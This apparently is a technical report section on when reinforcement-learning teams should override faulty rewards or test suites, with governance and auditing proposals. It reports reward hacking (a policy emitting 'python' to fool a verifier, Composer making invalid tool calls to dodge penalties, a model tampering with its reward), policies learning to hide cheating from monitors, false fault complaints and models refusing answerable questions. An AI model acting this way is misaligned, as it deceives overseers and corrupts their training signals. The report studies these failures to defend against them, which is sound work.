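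Zhang's result may understate the value of a good repair, because the extra tests wrongly rejected some sound programs. Weak evidence also suggests that the benefit was concentrated on problems where the original tests had gaps. Training on the extra tests gave a result 1.60 points better on 47 new problems with known gaps, and 0.03 points better on the other 81. However, five problems accounted for 60% of that advantage, and the pattern did not clearly recur in the other two models.

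Wrong acceptances can still do a lot of damage if the policy can exploit them, as the policy that learned to write "python" shows. The comparison is also limited because the two studies used different models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with random errors in which the score without errors was 20.8. At the same combined error rate, the score fell to 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and to 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

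The website study fits the same explanation, since an agent can never earn the completion reward for an impossible task. Agents trained on repaired sites succeeded on 37.2% of tasks in WebShop, a separate shopping benchmark, compared with 29.6% for agents trained on unrepaired sites.

### Inferring the intended reward

A team without a tested repair can try to infer the reward that the designer meant to write. Inverse reward design, the 2017 method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers each intention she might have had and calculates how likely she would have been to write the reward she did:

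probability of an intention, given the written reward ∝ prior probability of that intention × probability of writing this reward with that intention

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term depends on how well the written reward would have worked:

probability of writing a reward with a given intention ∝ e^(β × value of the behavior that the reward produces)

The value is how well the behavior serves that intention in the designer's environment, and β measures how reliably she chooses rewards that work. To get a probability, the method divides the expression by its sum over all the rewards she might have written.

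Suppose Alice could have written either "stay off the grass" or "ignore the grass". If she wants to protect the grass, a robot that stays on the path is worth 10 to her and one that cuts across is worth 7. With β equal to 1, the probability that she writes "stay off the grass" is e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 95%. If she cares only about speed, the values are reversed and the probability is about 5%. Her written reward therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of protecting the grass.

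For lava, which Alice's environment lacked, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1, so what she wrote leaves the prior probability unchanged.

Test suites have the same limitation. Inverse reward design is most informative about inputs like those the designer considered, but many disputes concern inputs she overlooked. It also can't identify an intention missing from its list of candidates. A team could reasonably use it to decide which verdicts to distrust, but should be reluctant to train on the inferred reward without other evidence.

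*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes collecting new evidence instead. Its method keeps the written reward and adds a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

People compare pairs of the agent's behaviors, and the method learns a correction that makes the repaired reward fit their choices. The paper argues that a badly flawed reward may need correcting in only a few situations. In the paper's experiments, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

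This method suits a presumption in favor of the written objective because it starts from what the designer wrote. But the correction reproduces any mistakes shared by the people making the comparisons, and it may be wrong in situations that nobody compared.

Some questions need a decision from the designer. Rajan found five scientific graders that accepted wrong results and repaired four of them. The fifth accepted a map whose values had all been multiplied by 1.34. Repairing it required an expert to decide how much error the task should allow, because more testing could not settle that question. In such a case, the team should withdraw the task and ask for a decision.

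### Matching the remedy to the evidence

The percentages below depend on the costs assumed earlier, so a team should replace them with its own.

| Evidence | Strongest justified remedy |
|---|---|
| Less than a 20% chance that a program's score is wrong | Keep the score |
| At least a 20% chance that the score is wrong | Ignore the program |
| At least a 40% chance that the suite is faulty, if a faulty suite would misjudge half the programs | Withdraw the task |
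| A reproduced fault, but no clear record of intent | Withdraw the task and ask the designer |
| A reproduced fault and an inferred reward that nobody has confirmed | Withdraw the task and show the designer the inferred reward |
| A reproduced fault and clear intent, but an untested repair | Withdraw the task until the team has tested the repair |
| More than a 75% chance that all three claims hold for one program, after someone has checked the correct score | Change that program's reward |
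| More than a 75% chance that all three claims hold for the suite, and a repair that passes known correct solutions and fails known wrong ones | Repair the test and return the task to training |

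## Preventing the trained model from exploiting overrides

The policy writes the programs that reviewers and detectors examine, so its behavior affects which overrides the team makes. If an override changes a reward, training strengthens whatever behavior led to it, even if that behavior misled the reviewers.

### How an override becomes part of the objective

Let r be the written objective's reward for a program and r′ the replacement reward. Let o be 1 if the team overrides and 0 if it doesn't. The policy then learns from

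effective reward = r + o × (r′ − r)

If a program fails its tests, r is 0, and an override can raise the effective reward to 1. If a program passes by cheating, r is 1, and an override can lower the effective reward to 0. Training therefore favors behavior that causes upward overrides and avoids downward ones. For the same reason, training against a monitor can teach a policy to hide its cheating.

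Suppose the policy can end an answer with a complaint that the test suite is wrong, and a complaint earns full reward if reviewers accept it. On one hard task with a sound suite, honest attempts pass 3% of the time, and reviewers wrongly accept 5% of complaints. In a group with six honest attempts and two complaints, the expected mean reward is 0.035. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a complaint's expected advantage is +0.015 and an honest attempt's is −0.005. Training therefore makes complaints more common, even though the suite is sound.

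A 5% false-alarm rate would be good for most reviewers, and it would do no harm on a task that the policy passes 25% of the time, because honest attempts would earn more reward. The problem arises on the hardest tasks, where faulty suites are also most common, so the team can't just disregard complaints about those tasks.

One company found that a policy can also exploit a rule that ignores a program, although such a rule seems safer because it gives no reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on sessions with real users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls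 as failures. Cursor reported this itself and didn't say how often Composer did it.

The coding run could have the same weakness. When two of eight programs pass, each failing program gets an advantage of −0.58, but an ignored program gets 0. The model benefits from getting programs ignored only when they are mostly ones that would have failed. Getting programs ignored at random doesn't help it, because the advantages in a group average zero.

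### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. In its main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as the goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker under the banker goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor under the doctor goal.

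If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does:

expected reward function under policy A = expected reward function under policy B, for every A and B

For example, if each parent is equally likely to say either career, asking either one gives an even chance of each goal.

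An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White is the rewarded side half the time in either case, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by switching the reward and then losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. A fixed quota of overrides would have a similar weakness, because the policy couldn't change how many overrides the team made but could affect which programs received them.

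The stronger condition is that the learning process must be uninfluenceable, meaning the reward function depends only on facts the agent cannot control. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using the reward it would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy.

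An experiment tested this on a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, a pile of money or a stethoscope. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1.

| What the parents say | Reward the ordinary agent expects | Reward it gets under the correct goal | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
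| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes steps getting an answer it could already predict. In the second, it takes the money without asking, because either parent's answer would commit it to the less rewarding goal. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

For overrides, the incentive to manipulate disappears in any of three situations:

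- The replacement reward equals the original.
- The override doesn't affect what the policy learns.
- Nothing the policy does changes the chance of an override or the choice of replacement.

The last condition still allows the reward to depend on the program. The policy should be able to earn a better score by writing a better program, but not to affect which scoring rule the team applies. A team could come close to this by judging a suite only from its text, the designer's notes and programs written by an earlier, frozen copy of the model, but that copy may never have produced the exploit that exposes the fault.

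Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The agent they consider knows how the process works and plans around it, which a policy in training may not do. But Composer's broken tool calls show that reinforcement can lead a model to such a loophole in practice.

### When policies exploit errors in the reward

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, first with a correct verifier and then with verifiers that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, such as "python".

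| Checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both words earned the same reward, but models trained on "Certainly" put the word before mostly correct reasoning, while those trained on "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

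The researchers then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. The damage depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases associated with right answers kept accuracy from rising as far as it should. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to die out. The trigger "python" did not harm a different model that never wrote the word during training.

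A separate test varied how often the trigger was rewarded. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, it delayed learning substantially but no longer caused a complete collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, even though their accuracy started at about 20% and the trigger was initially more rewarding than an honest attempt. Honest accuracy probably rose past 50% before the trigger became common. Comparing 3% with 5% therefore indicates the initial direction of training on the hard task, but not necessarily the outcome.

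A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training on it gave worse results. Policies also learned to avoid checker errors that lowered their reward. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

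Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closest to the choice between solving a task and blaming its tests. In their coding experiments, a small language model reads a Python function and gives one of two verdicts. Calling it correct always pays b, whether or not it is. Calling it buggy pays r if the model also supplies an input on which a checker confirms the failure, which it can do with probability p on buggy functions. On those functions, the honest verdict pays better on average when

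p × r ÷ b > 1

They tested this on code, logic puzzles and math questions where the unchecked option was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the honest verdict abandoned. Six of the seven conditions had a ratio at which every run abandoned it, and the highest such ratio ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 across those conditions. The worked example's ratio is 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6, which is in the range where runs abandoned the honest verdict.

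Some runs just below 1 recovered because the models got better at producing valid proofs or answers before they stopped attempting them. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine models trained with a real checker stayed honest, while all nine trained with random rewards collapsed. The random rewards had the same initial average as the checker's, but improvement did not raise them. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier applied to the collapsed models' internal activations could still separate the true cases from the false ones, so the models still represented the right answer even though they no longer gave it.

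A complaint channel could be harder to control than this experiment suggests. Bottman and Oblomkov fixed the reward for the unchecked verdict, but training on accepted complaints could also make complaints more persuasive. The 3% and the 5% might both rise, and the outcome would depend on which rose faster.

Natural errors in test suites don't always have this effect. In Zhang's runs with leaky Python tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat over 400 steps in two small models and fell in a third. The share didn't grow in an extension to 800 steps either. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were all different and showed no sign of a common trick.

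Egashira and colleagues, Zhang, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not test an override channel. A complaint channel is probably more like the "python" trigger than like Zhang's leaky tests, because the same kind of complaint could work on thousands of tasks, while a gap in one test suite usually rewards a mistake specific to that problem.

### Whether rewarded reports stay honest

A policy often has information that would help the team. It may have tried several solutions and found that the problem statement contradicts the tests, or it may have cheated. Recent research suggests that models can learn to report this information honestly, but the reports become unreliable when dishonest ones earn more reward.

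The most encouraging result comes from training without rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of cost, and told it not to reveal the goal.

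When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no secret goal. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false confessions, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Supplying an innocent cover story reduced the details it revealed in only one of four tasks. But the fine-tuned model still pursued the secret goals about as often as before. The experiment didn't test whether the model would keep confessing after further training in which its confessions affected its rewards.

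*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares copies of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, after giving each copy different beliefs about what the grader rewards. The late copy broke its promises far less often, 9% of the time, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early copy's behavior depended much less on those beliefs. The comparison covers only two copies on two tasks, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally makes a model's behavior depend more on such beliefs.

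Models can also judge a sound objective to be faulty even when they aren't rewarded for doing so. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked language models to judge from a verified record whether a source of reward information was honest. Three large models reliably identified dishonest sources but sometimes judged honest ones to be dishonest. Their mistakes depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer in a single token, and might do better if they could reason first.

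Rewarding fault reports can make false ones much more common. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the payoff ratio for confirmed bugs to 3, their two code models found more of the real bugs but also began calling correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. At a ratio of 2, the share ended about where it started. The false reports earned no reward, since no input could make a correct program fail. The models had carried over the habit of reporting bugs from faulty programs, where it was rewarded.

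Penalizing the policy for rejected complaints would remove false complaints, but also honest ones that reviewers find hard to confirm. In the worked example, a penalty of c gives a complaint an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.95c, which falls below the 0.03 for an honest attempt once c exceeds about 0.021. However, GRPO can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for models that can answer a question or decline, and the same algebra applies here. If seven programs fail and earn 0, one rejected complaint gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.02 or 1, while an accepted complaint gets +2.65. When complaints are rare, training therefore discourages them unless reviewers accept more than half.

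Che and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Within ten updates, the models were declining questions they could still answer. The average reward rose toward zero because refusals replaced penalized mistakes, so the training curve looked like progress. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent this, because its pull weakens as the models come to refuse nearly every question.

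Their solution was to require a confidence estimate with every answer. They rewarded correct answers and accurate estimates, and waited until after training to decide which answers to withhold. This made the models more accurate and better calibrated, and they answered more questions.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) instead rewards a model for explaining why a question has no answer. The model earns 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for a correct explanation, but is penalized for declining an answerable one. This scoring requires knowing in advance which questions are answerable, so a training team could use it only on suites whose faults the team already knows.

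### Defenses and their costs

**Neutral reports.** The team can ask for a report with every program and use it as evidence, but never let it change that program's reward. This removes the reward for false complaints, but it also gives the policy no reason to report accurately. To provide one, the team could adapt Che and colleagues' method by requiring each report to state a probability that the test suite is wrong, then scoring that probability with a Brier penalty on suites already known to be faulty or sound. The policy can't change whether such a suite is faulty, so this part of the reward is uninfluenceable. The team would need a steady supply of these known suites, and they would have to look like the rest, because a policy could learn to report accurately only when it recognizes one of them.

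**Ignoring programs.** During a run, the team can ignore disputed programs but never raise their rewards. A false complaint then earns no extra reward, although it may still help a failing program escape a negative advantage. Cursor's fix works when the policy caused the problem, as with a malformed tool call. For disputed suites, leaving out all eight programs is safer because the update then has no comparison that could favor the complaint. The team loses useful training whenever the suite was sound, and it also loses the benefit of correcting wrongful rejections, which can be large when only one program in eight is right.

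**Deciding between runs.** If the objective stays fixed until a run ends, the policy cannot gain an override through its behavior during that run. But it also trains on any specification error for the whole run, and the policies in the "python" experiment would have collapsed long before anyone intervened. The *Avalon-M1* team found one collection of tasks in which 982 lacked programs they needed, and waiting could have wasted every attempt on those tasks. A reasonable compromise is to withdraw tasks during a run but raise rewards only between runs.

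Some detectors should be held out, meaning that they have no effect on rewards or overrides, so that training puts no direct pressure on the policy to avoid them. Suppose a detector used for overrides and a held-out detector each flag 10% of rewarded programs at the start. If the first later flags 2% and the second still flags 10%, the policy has probably learned to avoid the first, although detectors can also weaken because stronger policies make subtler mistakes. The team can't use the held-out detector's evidence when deciding individual overrides. It also has to limit how often it uses that detector's results to choose which copy of the model to keep, because repeated selection would gradually favor copies that avoid the held-out detector too.

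**Trusted reviews.** More reliable reviewers could decide a random share of complaints. If they never accept a false complaint, they need to handle 40% of complaints to reduce the acceptance rate from 5% to 3% in the worked example. On a task that the policy solves 1% of the time, they would need to handle 80%. A related experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that occasional checks may not be enough. Using a correct checker on one step in ten largely restored accuracy when the errors had only limited learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

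Capping the number of overrides per task limits how much reward the policy can earn by complaining. Over twenty passes, the policy writes 160 programs for the hard task. If all of them are complaints, reviewers accept about eight, whereas 160 honest attempts would pass about five times. With a cap of two accepted complaints per task, complaining stops earning reward after about 40 programs. The policy can then return to honest attempts, provided it still makes some. A cap also limits legitimate corrections, so a person should examine the test suite when a task reaches it. A per-task cap does little if complaints succeed on every task, since two overrides on each of 10,000 tasks would still allow 20,000 in total. The team therefore also needs a limit for the whole run.

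The team should monitor the override rate during training. If one program in 500 normally qualifies for an override, a pass through the coding run should produce about 160 overrides. Even allowing for the correlation among programs written for the same task, a count above about 240 would be hard to attribute to chance. The team should also check the trend every few steps, because a whole pass may be too long to wait. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

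Developers should count overrides that raise rewards separately from those that lower them, because the total could stay the same if false complaints succeed more often while cheating becomes harder to detect. An increase in overrides that raise rewards may be legitimate, since a better policy can find real faults that earlier ones missed. To tell the difference, someone has to check a random sample of the new overrides against evidence that the policy didn't supply.

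## Who sets the threshold and who audits it

A training team with a launch date to meet can bend an override rule as easily as the policy being trained can, often without meaning to. Setting and auditing the threshold therefore requires several people whose interests differ.

### Four separate jobs

Someone writes the objective, someone sets the threshold, reviewers judge individual cases, and an auditor checks how well the rule works. Problems arise when one person does two of these jobs.

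| Job | What this person decides | A risky second job |
|---|---|---|
| Author | What the objective rewards | Judging her own cases, because she may defend her tests or remember an intention that fits them |
| Threshold setter | How much evidence each kind of override needs | Running the training, because delay will seem more costly than a missed fault |
| Case reviewer | How likely a fault is in this case | Setting the threshold, because she can move it to get the verdict she wants |
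| Auditor | Whether past verdicts and probabilities were right | Reviewing the same cases, because she will repeat her own mistakes |

The author is still the best witness to what she meant, so reviewers should question her before they decide.

Under the losses assumed earlier, halting the coding run loses 80,000 units and ignoring a fault in a shared verifier loses 1.6 million, so the threshold for halting is about a 5% chance that the fault is real. Shortly before a launch, the team might put the loss from halting ten times higher. That raises the threshold to 800,000 ÷ (800,000 + 1,600,000), or 33%, and the team continues training despite an alarm that has a 20% chance of being genuine. The delay does real harm, so the new estimate may be sincere. But the team bears the delay itself, while most of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people.

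Something similar seems to have happened with monitoring at OpenAI. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives ignored them to meet release deadlines, and OpenAI's models later attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Reporting lines can create the same pressure. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice president for both research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. But this arrangement doesn't always favor speed. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found more deception and more unauthorized actions, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

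A small team that can't spare four people should at least fix its thresholds before the run starts and bring in an auditor from outside the team.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because of faulty rewards. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks and their graders before continuing.

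In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It asked owners to test and fix their own environments, which made them judges of their own work, but every repaired environment also had to pass a rebuilt review. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

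Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. An audit of overrides alone would miss these mistakes, because a dismissed flag leads to no override.

To test what missed faults can do, the company also trained a model on 80 real environments it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. An ordinary run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones, so the experiment probably overstates the usual harm. Even so, a team that counts lost accuracy as the only harm from a missed fault will set its threshold too high.

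OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

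*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press summary by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

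Giving three people a veto makes it easier to stop a run. If each independently objects to 60% of bad safety cases and 10% of good ones, at least one will object to 94% of the bad cases and 27% of the good ones. Shared deadlines would make their errors less independent. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so it does not rest with one level of management.

Anthropic's post gives no probability at which evidence of a fault requires the company to change or stop training. Neither 卜's nor thezvi's outline of OpenAI's guidelines includes one. OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August until it had "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*), but it attached no number to that condition.

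eWeek reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. That makes sense for a pause, since even a 5% chance of a serious shared fault can justify one. It would be a bad rule for changing rewards, because a false alarm would then train the policy on incorrect rewards.

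OpenAI already assigns some parts of its safeguard decisions to different groups. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. A team could organize overrides similarly, with an advisory group proposing thresholds before each training run.

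### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | What it could learn about training objectives |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, using training data and records of interventions |
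| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved models, outputs and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research comes closest to auditing overrides, because the intervention records should show when OpenAI changed a run. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

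The assessors' access falls well short of the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which employees the assessors may talk to. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

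A more basic gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor of overrides would have to make this kind of check, comparing override decisions with the stated rule.

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned this could discourage others from speaking openly, while OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. Whichever side is right, a company should put in writing what its staff may tell an auditor.

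Outsiders can still find faults that a developer has missed. OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### What the law can reach

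The European Union has the strongest relevant powers. Annex XI of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. The Commission can also ask a provider under Article 93 to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

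These powers could expose a badly chosen objective, but probably only after training, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also sets no standard of proof for departing from a reward function.

California's SB 813, as drafted in spring 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, as drafted that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill would have specified when a developer should override a training objective, though AB 1405's independence rules would suit an auditor of overrides.

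Companies also decide how widely to apply their compliance procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU Act and California's frontier AI law, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from evading oversight. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how to handle a disputed reward in the middle of a training run.

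### Sampling overrides and cases left alone

Serious faults can go unnoticed when nobody checks cases that raised no alarm. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's unauthorized intrusions, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

An auditor should therefore sample the overrides and the cases left alone. For the cases left alone, suppose she checks n at random and finds no specification error. The method that required 11 faultless overrides for a 25% limit gives, for a 1% limit at the same 95% confidence:

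n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

If an auditor finds no errors in 299 cases, that supports a missed-error rate below 1%. If she finds one error, she needs 473 cases to support the same claim. Auditors also overlook errors, and one who notices only 80% of them needs about 373 cases with none found. The cases should come from different tasks, since programs for the same task tend to share faults.

A rate below 1% can still leave many errors undetected. One pass through the coding run produces 80,000 programs and about 160 overrides, so a 1% rate would mean nearly 800 missed errors, or about five for every override.

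Suppose some signal disputed 800 of the programs left alone, and none disputed the other 79,040. The auditor checks 100 of the disputed programs and finds 30 with wrong rewards, which suggests about 240 missed errors in that group. She then checks 300 undisputed programs and finds no errors, though that group could still contain almost 800. If she reports the groups separately, the team can see whether to improve its judgments or its detectors.

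A reviewer can apply the threshold correctly and still miss an error. If the threshold is 75% and the evidence makes it only 60% likely that the objective is wrong, the reviewer should leave the reward alone, even though the objective will be wrong in 60% of such cases. The auditor should count these misses separately from those in which someone ignored evidence or miscalculated, because only the latter call for better reviewing. If many errors are missed despite correct reviewing, the threshold may be too high or the evidence too weak.

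To check calibration near the threshold, the auditor can take 100 cases with stated probabilities between 70% and 80%, whether or not the team overrode them, and have them judged again from scratch. If 75 involve real faults, the 95% confidence interval is 65% to 83%, which is consistent with the stated probabilities. If only 55 do, the interval is 45% to 65%, and the team is overconfident near the threshold.

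Auditors can also check how the stated probabilities are distributed. If the threshold is 75% and reviewers put 40 cases between 75% and 80% but only eight between 70% and 75%, they are probably choosing the decision first and the number afterwards. Having reviewers record their probabilities before they know the threshold would prevent this.

The team should log every change of threshold, with the old and new values, the reason, the person responsible and any disputes still open. It should also calculate how the change would have affected past cases. Among the 1,000 disputed suites in the earlier example, whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% adds 50 overrides. About 36 would be right and 14 wrong. If a wrong override does three times as much harm as a right one prevents, the change does slightly more harm than good. A new threshold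 should apply only to disputes that arise after the change, so that nobody can lower it to win a dispute already under way.

### Reviewing a past decision

An auditor who disagrees with an override has to decide whether to reverse it. American appeal courts face the same question, and *Conservatorship of O.B.* (2020) settled how California's courts should answer it under the clear and convincing standard. A trial court had given the mother and sister of a young woman with autism legal authority over parts of her life. The young woman appealed, arguing that the evidence was too weak. The appeal court upheld the order, reasoning that the higher standard applies only at trial.

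The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an appeal court must ask whether a reasonable judge could have found the disputed fact highly probable on the whole record. The appeal court must still view the record in the light most favorable to the side that won at trial, and respect the trial judge's assessment of witnesses and choice between conflicting evidence, rather than decide the case again.

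An auditor reviewing an override should therefore apply the team's actual threshold. Suppose a team changed a program's reward because three signals gave a combined ratio of 144 and a 94% probability that the reward was wrong, but the team had never corrected for the signals' overlap. With the corrected ratio of 12 from the earlier example, the probability is 57%. No reasonable reviewer could reach the 75% threshold on the same evidence, so the auditor should reverse the decision, even though the reward is more likely wrong than right.

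Now suppose the evidence was an interview in which the designer explained what she meant. At a base rate of 10%, a reviewer who gave her account a likelihood ratio of 30 would reach a probability of 77%. The auditor might have given it 25 and reached 74%. The auditor should let the override stand, because the difference is a matter of judgment and the reviewer heard the designer answer questions.

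Appeals courts defer to trial courts partly because they cannot easily repeat a trial. A training auditor can run the program again, recalculate the probability and check the problem statement, so she should do all three herself. Deference makes sense for evidence she can't reproduce, such as an interview with a designer who has since left.

This kind of review tests whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it was right. A rule could produce hundreds of reasonable decisions and still be badly calibrated, so to measure error rates, someone in the sampling audit has to judge each case afresh without knowing the original verdict.

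Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* offers a partial model for outside review. OpenAI had found that some of its graders accidentally scored models' written reasoning, and it analyzed whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood's reviewer examined the evidence and mostly agreed with the company. An override auditor could publish a similar assessment, but should choose which decisions to examine.

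### A public number or case-by-case discretion

A fixed, public threshold is harder to change under pressure, and outsiders can check decisions against it. But a single number can't suit every decision, since the earlier thresholds ranged from 5% for stopping a run to 75% for changing a reward.

Keeping the threshold secret would do little to stop a policy from gaming it, because training favors whatever behavior falls on the side of the threshold that earns more reward, whether or not the policy was ever given its value.

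The industry may eventually agree on shared rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI has also proposed common thresholds that developers would have to meet before building more capable models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that OpenAI left the exact threshold open. Those rules would cover a model's capabilities and safeguards, so training teams would still need their own rules for faulty rewards.

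It would be sensible to publish a short table of the thresholds for each kind of override and the estimates of harm used to set them. Staff could then use discretion only to choose a milder remedy or to pause a run in an emergency. Changing a reward on evidence that falls short of the published threshold would require someone outside the dispute to set a new threshold, which would apply from the next run.
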